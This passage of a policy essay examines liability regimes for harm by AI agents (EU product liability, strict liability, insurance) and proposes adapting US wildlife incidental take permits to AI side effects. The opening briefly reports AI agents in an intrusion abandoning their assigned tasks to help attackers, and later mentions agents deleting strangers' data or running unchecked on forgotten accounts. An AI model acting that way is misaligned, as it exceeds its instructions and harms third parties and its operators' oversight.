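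The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion that abandoned their own tasks to help the group were arguably on a frolic. If so, OpenAI would be liable for agents that strayed slightly from their instructions but not for those that strayed furthest. That rule makes some sense for human employees, because victims can sue the employee directly. AI agents can't be sued, so the rule would leave victims with the least protection against the worst failures.

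### Defective products and the new European rules

Product liability is the form of strict liability most likely to matter soon, because European legislators have extended it to software. The victim has to prove a defect instead of carelessness. In American law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. Weil and colleagues explain that courts judge design and warnings by a standard much like reasonable care. They add that a company may avoid product liability altogether if it provides its agent as a service. Florida's attorney general is testing a product liability theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

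The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). It defines software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. If a defective model makes an agent defective, the victim can usually claim from the model's developer too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer.

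A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble to the European Union directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by "listing all conceivable side effects". Company Y's warning that its assistant might take unexpected actions would therefore do little to protect it from liability.

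It is less clear what people are entitled to expect of the booking fleet. An agent that wipes a stranger's photo collection looks defective. But with the $150,000 safeguard in place, only one task in 500,000 harms anyone, so a court could decide that people are not entitled to expect better. The remaining victims would then bear their own losses, as they do under negligence.

The directive makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the company does not. It will also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A victim might therefore win without an investigation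 as expensive as METR's.

A company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product, although member states can remove this defence for certain products. A company can also argue that the defect arose after release, but not if it came from the company's own updates or its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

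The most important limit is on the losses that victims can recover. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Harm caused by a defective agent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A false fire warning makes a hotel guest fall and break a leg | Yes |
| A stranger's family photographs are lost | Yes, unless they can be restored for free |
| A car rental firm's booking records are lost | No, because the data are for professional use |
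| A hotel loses $2,000 in bookings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Private documents leak from a cloud provider | No, though data protection law may apply |

The directive therefore covers almost none of the harm in the booking fleet example or the Hugging Face case. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves the client to bear the losses from its AI agent, and the directive does not make companies pay for lost money. The directive also does not cover internal tests, because a company is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service.

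### Attempts to go further

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to prove that the fault had caused their loss. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

The incidents of 2026 have revived the debate. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October session in which socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development, which would close the gap for internal tests. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks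 on their own.

Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient for autonomous agents. But the Act's main sanction is a fine, which does not compensate a business that has lost money because of an agent.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy, but they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer whose agent crashed a hotel's website could therefore argue that nobody would have foreseen the crash. The hotel would still have to prove negligence or some other ground for its claim.

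The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. A Rhode Island bill from the same year, S 358, would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using those models.

In Singapore, product liability is narrow and does not cover losses from AI, but IMDA's group discussed how a strict liability rule for agents might work. The model developer, the company that builds the agent and the deployer could share liability, so that a victim could claim from any of them. They would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Since dividing it could take a long time, the law might name one company to pay the victim first.

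The group also considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within a certain number of steps from the agent's act. In the case of Alice's assistant, cloud provider Z would probably receive compensation under a one-step limit, but the customers whose identities were stolen after their documents leaked would not.

Some members objected that strict liability would treat developers who invest in testing and safeguards the same as those who do not, but developers whose safeguards prevent harm would pay less compensation. The fleet's developer would pay $40,000 with the first safeguard and $200,000 without it. The group's worry about open-ended liability is more convincing, because harm from an agent can spread much further than harm from an explosion, and a company cannot budget for a loss it cannot estimate.

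### Harm too large for anyone to pay

Weil is mainly concerned with disasters. He argues in Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the developer would have no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could be.

Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10,000. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, but it would reduce the company's expected loss by only $5,000.

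*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that current American law falls short because victims must prove negligence and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. Weil would apply strict liability and add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of uninsurable disaster. If the company in the example had five such near misses a year, punitive damages of $2 million for each would equal the $10 million of expected harm. A safeguard that halved both the near misses and the risk of disaster would then save the company $5 million a year, so it would be worth buying.

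One objection is that companies might prevent the near misses without making a disaster less likely, for example by keeping their agents away from organisations that are likely to sue. Weil answers in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the size of the award should depend heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This principle is right but would be very hard to apply, because a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened and then decide how much it can infer about that probability from one accident.

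The U.S. Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If a near miss cost its victim $50,000, a $2 million punitive award would be forty times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, and most victims of a disaster would not be parties.

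Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers do not bear the risks they create for others. His critics seem right about the worst disasters, since nobody may be able to collect damages afterwards and the calculation for near misses is highly speculative. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also considers what other policies might be needed where liability after the event falls short. Ordinary compensation is enough for the booking fleet because its developer can afford to pay for all the harm the fleet causes.

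### Insurance and defendants who cannot pay

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

The fleet would be easy to insure. With an average of 20 independent incidents a year, the number would almost always be between 11 and 29, so compensation would rarely exceed $58,000. A large developer could pay this out of its revenue. But a few models underlie the agents of many companies, as Weil and colleagues point out, so a single flaw could cause thousands of accidents at once. Such a flaw would make insurers' costs much harder to predict, because the claims would no longer be independent.

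Insurance can also encourage care if safer developers pay lower premiums. Weil and colleagues, three of whom work for an insurance group, expect insurers to invest in evaluating AI agents for this purpose. But if insurers cannot tell safe agents from dangerous ones, developers will all pay similar premiums, and strict liability will give them little reason to make their agents safer.

Some victims will find nobody to sue. Stone and Stone's *Python Hunting* compares abandoned robots to the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released into the Florida Everglades. By the time the snakes had driven native species towards extinction, nobody could identify the people responsible. Stone and Stone suggest licensing and tagging high-risk machines, as regulators do with exotic animals. A software agent that keeps running on a forgotten account could cause similar problems.

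The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of companies that are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without using public money. An industry levy could fund such a scheme, though careful developers would then help pay the compensation that careless ones owe.

### What strict liability would ask of developers

Under a strict rule, the fleet's developer would have to set aside about 0.4 cents per task or buy insurance. It could choose how to reduce that cost, since the rule would not require it to test its agents, monitor them or document its decisions.

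A right to compensation is not worth much to a hotel if claiming $2,000 means hiring a lawyer. The developer could offer a claims process that pays for small losses on basic evidence, such as server logs showing when the site failed and which agents were visiting. This would cost both sides less than going to court.

The hotel also has to know whose agent caused the damage, which may be difficult if agents from several companies visit its site around the same time. Each agent would need to identify the company responsible for it, and that company would need to keep records long enough to check a claim. Strict liability gives developers an incentive to make their agents hard to trace, because they don't pay for damage that nobody can trace to them. The law would therefore have to require agents to carry identification, as it requires cars to have number plates.

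## Incidental take permits in United States wildlife law

United States wildlife law bans the killing of protected animals, but a company that expects to kill some in the course of lawful work can apply beforehand for an incidental take permit. The permit limits how many animals the company may harm and requires it to do something for the species in exchange for the permit. Compensation, by contrast, comes after the harm and somebody has to claim it, so it can't help an animal that has been killed.

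Incidental take permits matter only if the law bans incidental harm. For decades the government held that its main wildlife statute banned such harm, but in 2026 it adopted the view that the statute bans only intentional harm.

### A ban with an exception

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to ensure that anything they do, fund or authorise is unlikely to jeopardise a protected species or destroy habitat designated as critical to it. Section 9, which also binds private people and companies, forbids them to "take" an endangered animal. Congress defined "take" as to harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture or collect. The Fish and Wildlife Service enforces the ban for most land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service (the Fisheries Service) enforces it for most marine species.

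Before 1982, a builder whose bulldozers would crush a few protected butterflies could not lawfully go ahead, however much they offered to do for the rest. Congress changed this in 1982, following the example of San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, where developers had agreed to preserve most of the habitat of some rare butterflies in return for building houses on part of it. Section 10 now lets the government permit a take that is "incidental to, and not the purpose of" a lawful activity (quoted in *Loggerhead Turtle v. County Council of Volusia County*, a federal appeals court ruling; Hatchett, 1998). The permit covers only side effects, so a collector cannot get a permit to take a condor for its feathers.

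The Act's penalties depend on the violator's state of mind. Someone who knowingly violates the ban can go to prison for up to a year, while someone who violates it unknowingly risks only a small civil penalty. Any citizen can also ask a court to stop a violation without proving that the violator was at fault.

### Applying for a permit

The company planning the Buckeye wind farm in Ohio expected its turbines to kill about five endangered Indiana bats a year. The deaths would not help generate electricity, so they were a side effect, and the company applied for an incidental take permit.

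An applicant must first prepare a habitat conservation plan that covers the likely impact of the take, how the applicant will minimise and mitigate it, the money available to do so, and which alternatives the applicant rejected and why. A wind farm, for instance, could minimise the impact by stopping its turbines at low wind speeds, when bats fly most, so that it harms fewer of them. It could then mitigate the remaining harm, or make up for it, by protecting woodland that the bats use.

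Much of the bargaining happens before the formal application. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service unlocks the application form only after deciding that the plan meets its criteria. It then publishes a notice and gives the public 30 days to comment. Outsiders may therefore first see a plan after the agency has found it acceptable.

After the comment period, according to Hatchett's account of the statute, the Service must issue the permit if it finds that:

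1. The take will be incidental.
2. The applicant will minimise and mitigate its impacts "to the maximum extent practicable".
3. The applicant will provide enough money for the plan.
4. The take will not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild.
5. The applicant will carry out the plan and any extra measures that the Service requires.

None of these findings concerns whether the activity is worth the harm. The doctrine of double effect requires a benefit large enough to justify the harm, but section 10 would apply the same test to a casino and a hospital, as long as both were lawful. The statute limits harm to the species and lets the applicant judge whether the project is worthwhile.

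In *Union Neighbors United v. Jewell* (2016), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. accepted the Service's lenient reading of "to the maximum extent practicable." Opponents of the Buckeye wind farm had argued that the company should have stopped its turbines more often before turning to mitigation. Under the Service's reading, an applicant had done enough if its measures fully offset the impact on the bat population, even if it could have afforded to save more individual bats. The opponents won on a different point, because the Service had not properly considered an affordable alternative that would have killed fewer bats.

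This reading makes sense for a species, since a new colony can replace a lost one, but it would make less sense for human victims, since a benefit to one person cannot compensate another for harm.

The Fisheries Service's regulation, eCFR's *Permits for incidental taking of species*, requires every permit to specify the species and number of animals that may be taken, and the method of taking. The agency considers whether effective monitoring is available before it issues a permit, and it can require the holder to file reports or allow inspections. A group whose members do similar work in the same area can apply for a general permit. Each member then needs a certificate and must sign a statement that it understands the plan, will follow it and will pay its share. The statute requires the government to revoke a permit if the holder breaks its terms.

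In return, the holder gets an assurance called "No Surprises", which the government announced in 1994. If the holder is carrying out the plan properly and something unforeseen happens, such as a new disease among the bats, the agency cannot demand more land, water or money without the holder's consent. It may ask for changes within the existing plan, but it has to prove that the circumstances were unforeseen. If circumstances change in a way that someone could have foreseen, the holder owes only what the plan already provides for.

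No Surprises moves the risk of a bad forecast from the company to the species, or to taxpayers if the government pays for extra protection. The case for it is that few companies would commit money for decades if the terms could change every year. The promise seems to have mattered, since the Service approved only 14 plans in the first ten years after the 1982 amendment, but more than 200 by the summer of 1997.

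### The turtles of Volusia County

Female sea turtles lay their eggs on the beaches of Volusia County, Florida. The hatchlings emerge at night and crawl towards the brightest light, which on an undeveloped beach is the moon's reflection on the surf. Street lamps near a developed beach can draw them inland, where they may die. In June 1995 two women sued the county, with the loggerhead turtle and the green turtle as co-plaintiffs, for allowing cars and artificial lights that harmed turtles. The county applied for an incidental take permit about five weeks later.

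The permit the Service issued in November 1996 authorised eleven types of take, all from vehicles and related work on the beach, such as driving over unmarked nests. A separate part listed fifteen kinds of mitigation. One concerned lighting and required the county to survey the lights along the beach, correct its own and train people to manage them.

The county argued that the permit must also cover turtles harmed by the lights, because the Service would not have required so much work on lighting unless it expected such harm. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case. The appeals court reversed, holding that permission must be express and specific to an activity. Hatchett noted that a county attorney had written to the Service that the county wanted a permit for vehicles and was offering the lighting work as mitigation. The county could therefore comply with every condition of its permit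 and still be liable for harm caused by the lights.

That seems right, because the applicant had asked the Service to judge the effects of driving. If the court had interpreted the permit to cover lighting, it would have authorised a harm that the Service had not been asked to approve. The rule also gives applicants a reason to investigate, since a company that overlooks a way it harms animals has no protection when someone else notices. Rules based on knowledge or recklessness have the opposite effect, because they can favour a company that never investigated.

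### Small numbers and negligible impact

The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972, which covers whales, dolphins and seals, also bans take but allows exceptions for incidental harm. An authorisation for harassment alone lasts up to a year. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Takes of Marine Mammals Incidental to Specified Activities* (2026) announced one for a project to relocate research vessels at a naval station in Rhode Island. For longer or more harmful work, the agency can issue regulations lasting up to five years. Its rule for oil and gas surveys in the Gulf of Mexico, which disturb whales with loud pulses of sound, runs from April 2026 to April 2031.

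Under either procedure, the take must involve only "small numbers" of a species or stock and have a "negligible impact" on it. The test of small numbers counts the animals affected. The test of negligible impact asks what happens to the population, and an activity fails it if it is reasonably likely to harm the species by reducing annual survival or the number of young that join the population. With invented figures, the tests can give different answers:

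| Effect of a survey | Small numbers? | Negligible impact? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 10,000 dolphins briefly change course | Yes, 2% | Yes |
| 6,000 of 10,000 dolphins briefly change course | No, 60% | Probably |
| 2 whales die every year in a declining stock of 350 | Yes, under 1% | No |

The Fisheries Service once defined a small number as any number whose taking would have a negligible impact, which made the separate small-numbers test redundant. A federal court in California rejected that definition in 2003, in a case about naval sonar. In its 2021 rule for the Gulf surveys, the agency treated anything up to a third of a stock as a small number. That limit is generous, but it prevents a company from disturbing almost every animal in a stock on the ground that none of them will suffer much.

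Endangered Species Act permits have no equivalent of the small numbers test. The Act's test for harm to populations is also looser, because a project could slightly lower a species' birth rate without appreciably reducing the species' chances of survival and recovery.

### Does the Act ban incidental harm at all?

The Service's regulations had long defined "harm", one of the ten verbs in the definition of take, as an act that actually kills or injures wildlife. From 1981 the definition expressly included significant damage to habitat, if it killed or injured animals by impairing essential behaviour such as breeding, feeding or sheltering. A logger who cut down trees where a protected owl was nesting could therefore violate section 9 without wanting to hurt it.

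Landowners, timber companies and families who depended on logging challenged this definition in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). They argued that Congress had used "take" in its old sense of killing or capturing wild animals by direct force. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regulation by six votes to three.

Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, relied on the ordinary meaning of "harm", the Act's broad purpose, and the 1982 amendment. If section 9 banned only deliberate attacks on animals, people who harmed them incidentally would not need a permit, and people who attacked them deliberately could not get one, because section 10 excludes any take that is the purpose of the activity. The permit's existence therefore strongly suggested that Congress understood the ban to cover indirect harm.

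Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the other nine verbs all describe things people do *to* an animal, so "harm" should also mean an act "directed immediately and intentionally against a particular animal". He added that Congress had dealt with habitat elsewhere, by restricting federal projects under section 7 and letting the government buy land under section 5. The Act also bans the sale of animals "taken" unlawfully, which makes little sense for an animal that died because someone drained a marsh.

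Scalia answered that section 10 permits would still have a use if habitat damage were legal. For example, someone fishing for an unprotected kind of salmon may unavoidably catch a protected kind in the same net, which is an incidental take even on Scalia's narrow reading of "take".

The example shows that the permits do not prove the majority's case, but it also weakens the claim that a take must be intentional. The fisher does not want to catch the protected salmon any more than the logger wants to kill the owl, and either plan would succeed just as well if the protected animal were elsewhere. If the fisher needs a permit, the logger cannot be excused merely for having no aim to harm a protected animal. The two cases differ only in how the harm comes about, since a net acts directly on a fish, whereas felling a tree harms an owl through its nest.

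History also supports the majority on this point. Congress modelled the permits on the plan of the developers at San Bruno Mountain, who were building houses on butterfly habitat, not hunting or fishing.

### The rule and the directive of 2026

The Supreme Court decided *Sweet Home* under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to look for the best reading themselves.

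On 14 July 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service used that change to repeal their definitions of "harm", in *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026). They adopted Scalia's dissent as the single best reading of the Act and did not replace the definitions. They argued that the Supreme Court in *Sweet Home* had found the earlier definition permissible but had not held that the statute required it.

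The proposal had drawn about 358,000 comments. Opponents replied that the *Sweet Home* majority had relied on the statute's text, purpose and history, even though it also discussed deference. *Loper Bright* left earlier decisions based on *Chevron* standing as precedents. The agencies answered that this protects old regulations from challenge by outsiders but does not stop the government from changing its position.

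The rule directly concerned habitat, which was enough to make it important. Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Agencies Rescind “Harm” Definition* (2026) describes the old definition as the main way the Act affected private activities. Under the new rule, companies no longer need a permit to damage habitat, even if animals die as a result. Existing permits remain valid, though the agencies acknowledge that some holders may give theirs up and stop paying for mitigation.

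The consequences for people who killed animals more directly were less clear in July. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) announced that it would still be illegal to "directly injure or kill listed wildlife". But the law firm Holland & Hart's *ESA "Harm" Rescission* (2026) warned that the agencies' reasoning would narrow the ban in ways that went well beyond habitat.

The Service's director, Brian Nesvik, confirmed this in a directive on 14 September, the day the rule took effect. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026), a press release from a conservation group opposed to the change, lists the four elements that staff must now look for: an affirmative act, intentionally directed at an animal, with a direct and immediate effect, on a particular animal. Under the directive, a ship that accidentally hits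 a whale has not taken it, because "the vessel's course was not set against ...". Felling a tree full of bats is a take only if the purpose is to kill or capture them.

Under the directive, people are liable only for harm they do on purpose. A logger who is certain that cutting down a tree will kill the bats in it is as free to do so as one who has never thought about bats. English jurors may treat such a death as intended if the victim is human. Under the doctrine of double effect, the logger would at least have to show a good enough reason and try to spare the bats. Dan Ashe, who led the Service under President Obama, told the Associated Press for *Killing endangered wildlife is legal if they aren't the target* (2026) that the change relieves people of responsibility for "even consequences that can be easily predicted".

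The directive also greatly reduces the need for section 10 permits. Sandi Snodgrass, a lawyer at Holland & Hart whose clients include developers and energy companies, told the Associated Press that only people who act directly against animals, such as hunters, trappers, anglers and perhaps pesticide users, would still need permits. Some companies might apply anyway, she said, in case a later government reverses the policy or a citizen sues. They have reason to be careful, because the directive governs how the Service's staff read the Act but does not bind judges.

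The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Seeks to Protect America’s Wildlife From Trump Administration* (2026) reports that nine conservation groups sued on the day the rule appeared, arguing that the statute itself bans harming species by destroying their habitat. On 1 October, the Center and its allies asked to add the directive to their challenge. The Center's *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026) reports that the Fisheries Service has issued a similar memo.

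A coalition of 21 attorneys general has sued too. On 7 October the Justice Department asked for judgment without a trial in four cases in California and South Carolina, the first to reach that stage (Fortozo (2026), *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*). It also asked the judges to rule quickly, but they had not ruled by mid-October.

### Migratory birds: a ban without a general permit

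The Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 protects more than a thousand species of bird and makes it a crime to kill any of them without permission "by any means or in any manner". An ordinary violation carries up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $15,000, and prosecutors do not have to prove any state of mind. The Act has no equivalent of section 10 of the Endangered Species Act, and the government has never created a general permit for companies that kill birds incidentally.

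If the ban covers incidental deaths, a literal reading of the statute could make almost anyone with a large window guilty of a crime. A 2014 study by Scott Loss and colleagues estimated that collisions with buildings kill between 365 million and 988 million birds a year in the United States.

Courts have responded in different ways. In *United States v. FMC* (1978), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a pesticide maker whose contaminated pond had killed birds, although the company had not known that the pond was dangerous to them. In *United States v. Apollo Energies* (2010), which concerned birds trapped in oil equipment in Kansas, the Tenth Circuit agreed that the offence required no proof of intent. But it held that convicting someone who could not have foreseen the deaths would be unconstitutional, which adds a kind of negligence requirement to an offence that is supposed to require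 no fault. The court upheld convictions for deaths that occurred after the operators had been warned, and reversed one for an earlier death.

The Fifth Circuit rejected liability for incidental deaths altogether in *United States v. CITGO* (2015), where ducks had died in uncovered oil tanks at a refinery. It held that "take" in the Migratory Bird Treaty Act means a deliberate act directed at birds, and worried that any other reading would make the owners of windows, cars and cats liable. The Eighth and Ninth Circuits had already refused to apply the Act to birds that die because of logging.

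For years, prosecutors dealt with the law's breadth by charging selectively. They usually warned companies first and charged those that ignored cheap precautions. In 2013, Duke Energy's renewables business agreed to pay $1 million over the deaths of 14 golden eagles and 149 other birds at two Wyoming wind farms. Selective enforcement produced sensible results in many cases, but it left companies dependent on prosecutors' goodwill, because even those that did everything the Service recommended had no legal right to kill birds.

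The government's reading of the Act has changed with each administration. In December 2017 the Interior Department's chief lawyer concluded that the Act banned only intentional killing. A federal judge in New York, Valerie Caproni, struck that opinion down in August 2020, ruling that the words "by any means or in any manner" do not allow an exception based on purpose. The department put the narrow reading into a regulation in January 2021, and the next administration revoked it later that year. On 11 April 2025 the acting chief lawyer reinstated the 2017 opinion, according to Mondaq's *US Fish and Wildlife Service Proposes to Rescind the Regulatory Definition*. Judge Caproni's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, so the disagreement between the circuits remains.

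Without a permit system, each side has to defend an extreme reading of the law. A broad reading makes criminals of careful people who kill wildlife by accident, while a narrow one excuses an oil company that leaves its tanks uncovered to save the cost of netting. A permit could provide an intermediate rule, allowing a certain number of deaths if the company installs the netting.

### How well permits work

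A permit can protect a species only if someone knows what the species needs, and many plans have been weak on this. In 2006 Matthew Rahn, Holly Doremus and James Diffendorfer examined 22 plans that each covered several species. On average, about two-fifths of the species in a plan had not been confirmed to live in the area. Landowners have a reason to include such species, because the permit and its No Surprises assurance then cover any that turn up later, but an agency can hardly judge the impact on a species that nobody has found there.

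A 2012 study by the economists Christian Langpap and Joe Kerkvliet compared species that had conservation plans with similar species that did not, and found that those with plans were doing better. Larger plans seemed to help more. The study was observational, so the plans may not have caused the difference. Agencies and landowners may write plans for species that already have better prospects, and the study could adjust only for differences it could measure.

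Plans also fund a good deal of conservation. Commenters on the 2026 rule estimated that investors had spent about $483 million on habitat to supply permit holders with mitigation, and that the proposal alone had put off another $300 million in investment. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service replied that this market existed only because of a regulation they considered unlawful, so its losses deserved little or no weight. The estimates come from people with an interest in the market, and they measure spending rather than how many animals survived.

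The ban can backfire where landowners do not want a permit or cannot afford one. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied more than a thousand forest plots in North Carolina, where the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines. Owners near known colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, to keep woodpeckers from moving in and the ban from applying to their land.

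Monitoring after approval has been poor. Some of the best evidence concerns the statements that agencies issue under section 7, which excuse incidental take by federal projects much as a permit does for private ones. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 64 files on projects that had to submit monitoring reports. In 63% of the files, the Service's biologists could not account for all the reports. Without these reports, the Service may not know whether a project has exceeded its limit on take.

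Some limits are also hard to check because the deaths are hard to see. A whale killed by a ship usually sinks, so agencies may use an easier measurement instead of counting bodies. A federal court in Maryland found in 2024 that the Fisheries Service had chosen an "irrational surrogate" for the number of animals that vessels would hit in the Gulf of Mexico, according to a passage quoted in *La. v. NMFS*. The agency had also failed to treat deaths from oil spills as incidental take, although a spill had already reduced several of the populations involved.

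The most serious criticism is that harms that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. Suppose a population of 10,000 animals can grow by 4% a year, and each permit allows the loss of 50 animals a year, or 0.5%. Eight permits would cancel out the growth, and ten would shrink the population by about 1% a year, even though no single permit would appreciably reduce the population's chances of survival.

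An agency that considers the tenth application is supposed to take the other nine into account, which requires a running total. The Government Accountability Office found that the Service had a formal system for adding up take for only three of the 497 listed species in the western states. Refusals are rare. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li looked at 88,290 consultations on federal projects that the Service had recorded from 2008 to early 2015. No project had been stopped or extensively changed because the Service found that it would jeopardise a species. Developers may have removed the worst features of their plans before the Service reached a decision, which would be a success. But the result would be the same if officials judged each project against the whole species and never found one large enough to matter.

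Marine mammal law has a tool for this problem, although it was designed for commercial fishing. Scientists calculate a stock's "potential biological removal", the number of animals that people can kill in a year, from all causes, while the stock still reaches or stays at a healthy size:

PBR = N × ½R × F

N is a cautious estimate of the population, R is its maximum growth rate, and F is a safety factor between 0.1 and 1, which is lowest for endangered species. The formula uses half the maximum growth rate, so for a stock of 350 endangered whales that could grow by 4% a year, the result is 350 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.7 whales a year. A healthier stock of 10,000 with the same growth rate and a factor of 0.5 could lose 100 a year.

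The limit covers the whole stock rather than each company, so each new source of deaths leaves room for fewer deaths from the others. A less precise count also lowers the limit, because the limit is based on a cautious estimate of the stock's size. A fishing industry that wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to pay for a better survey.

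## What a permit for AI side effects would require

Something like an incidental take permit might suit the booking fleet, which causes a small, fairly steady amount of unwanted harm. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply such permits to AI agents, so this scheme is extrapolated from wildlife law. Stone and Stone also draw on wildlife law, but they use its rules on invasive species.

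Two existing proposals come fairly close to a permit for AI side effects. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, suggest that a public authority should set the highest failure rate it will accept from an AI system, and that the developer should prove statistically that the system does not exceed it. They compare this to a speed limit, which reflects a decision to tolerate some accidents for the sake of mobility. They do not work out how such certification would affect liability. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes tradable permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training, with safer developers needing fewer of them. Unlike a take permit, these would limit computing power rather than harm.

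### The ban and its exception

A permit is useful only if the law otherwise forbids the harm. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law is currently the main way the law governs advanced AI, because little regulation applies before harm occurs. A legislature would therefore have to start with a ban. The ban could cover particular harms, such as making a website unavailable, deleting a stranger's data, entering a system without permission, or holding hotel rooms and never releasing them. It could not cover every loss to outsiders, since an agent that books one hotel takes business from another.

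Suppose each incident without a permit carries a civil penalty of $10,000, whatever the developer knew or intended. With its first safeguard in place, the fleet causes 20 incidents a year, so the developer would owe $200,000 in penalties and $40,000 in compensation. To avoid paying this, it would buy the second safeguard, which costs $60,000 but prevents only $40,000 of harm. A permit that removed the penalties would prevent that waste.

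The saving is only $20,000 a year, however, so the permit would not be worth having if applying for it and monitoring the fleet cost more than that. Permits make most sense where the last few incidents are very expensive or impossible to prevent. Developers of similar agents could also share the cost through a general permit, as companies can under wildlife law.

The applicant would need a lawful purpose. Officials might not have to decide whether that purpose was worth the harm, because a developer that compensates every victim already has a reason to drop tasks that earn less than the damage they cause.

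### What the developer would have to offer

The main parts of a wildlife permit translate into the following application for the booking fleet:

| Part of the permit | The developer's offer |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 20 incidents and $40,000 of damage a year, with the data behind the estimate |
| Alternatives | The second safeguard, which the developer rejects because it costs more than the harm it prevents |
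| Mitigation | The first safeguard, and full payment to every business harmed |
| Secured funds | $60,000 in insurance or a separate account, enough for 30 average incidents |
| Limit | 30 incidents a year |
| Monitoring | Identification for every agent, logs, a way for outsiders to complain, and inspections |
| Reopening | A new review if the fleet passes the limit or the agents change substantially |

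The forecast is hard to make before release. A developer that ran 1.5 million realistic test tasks without causing any harm could be 95% confident that the true rate of harm was no higher than two in a million. Levy and Perl use a more demanding formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 1.5 trillion tasks to measure the rate to within one in a million. The fleet would need 150,000 years to complete that many. Officials could instead grant a provisional permit for the first five million tasks, during which they would expect about ten incidents, and use the results to decide on a full permit.

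Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. Under the wildlife regulation in eCFR, applicants should allow at least 120 days for processing, and a developer might replace the model behind its agents in less time. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update. The developer could move a small share of the fleet's tasks to the new version and transfer the rest only if incidents stayed within the forecast.

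An AI permit should not include a "No Surprises" promise. The fleet's developer can change its software much more easily than a landowner can change a plan that runs for decades, so the developer should bear the risk that its forecast is wrong.

### Choosing the number

A limit of 20 may seem natural for a fleet that expects 20 incidents, but the fleet would often pass it by bad luck. If incidents are independent, the number in a year, X, follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of passing a limit L is

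P(X > L) = 1 − Σ e^(−20) 20^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to L

For a limit of 20 this comes to about 44%, and for a limit of 30 about 1.3%. A higher limit protects the developer from bad luck but makes it harder to notice that the agents have become more dangerous:

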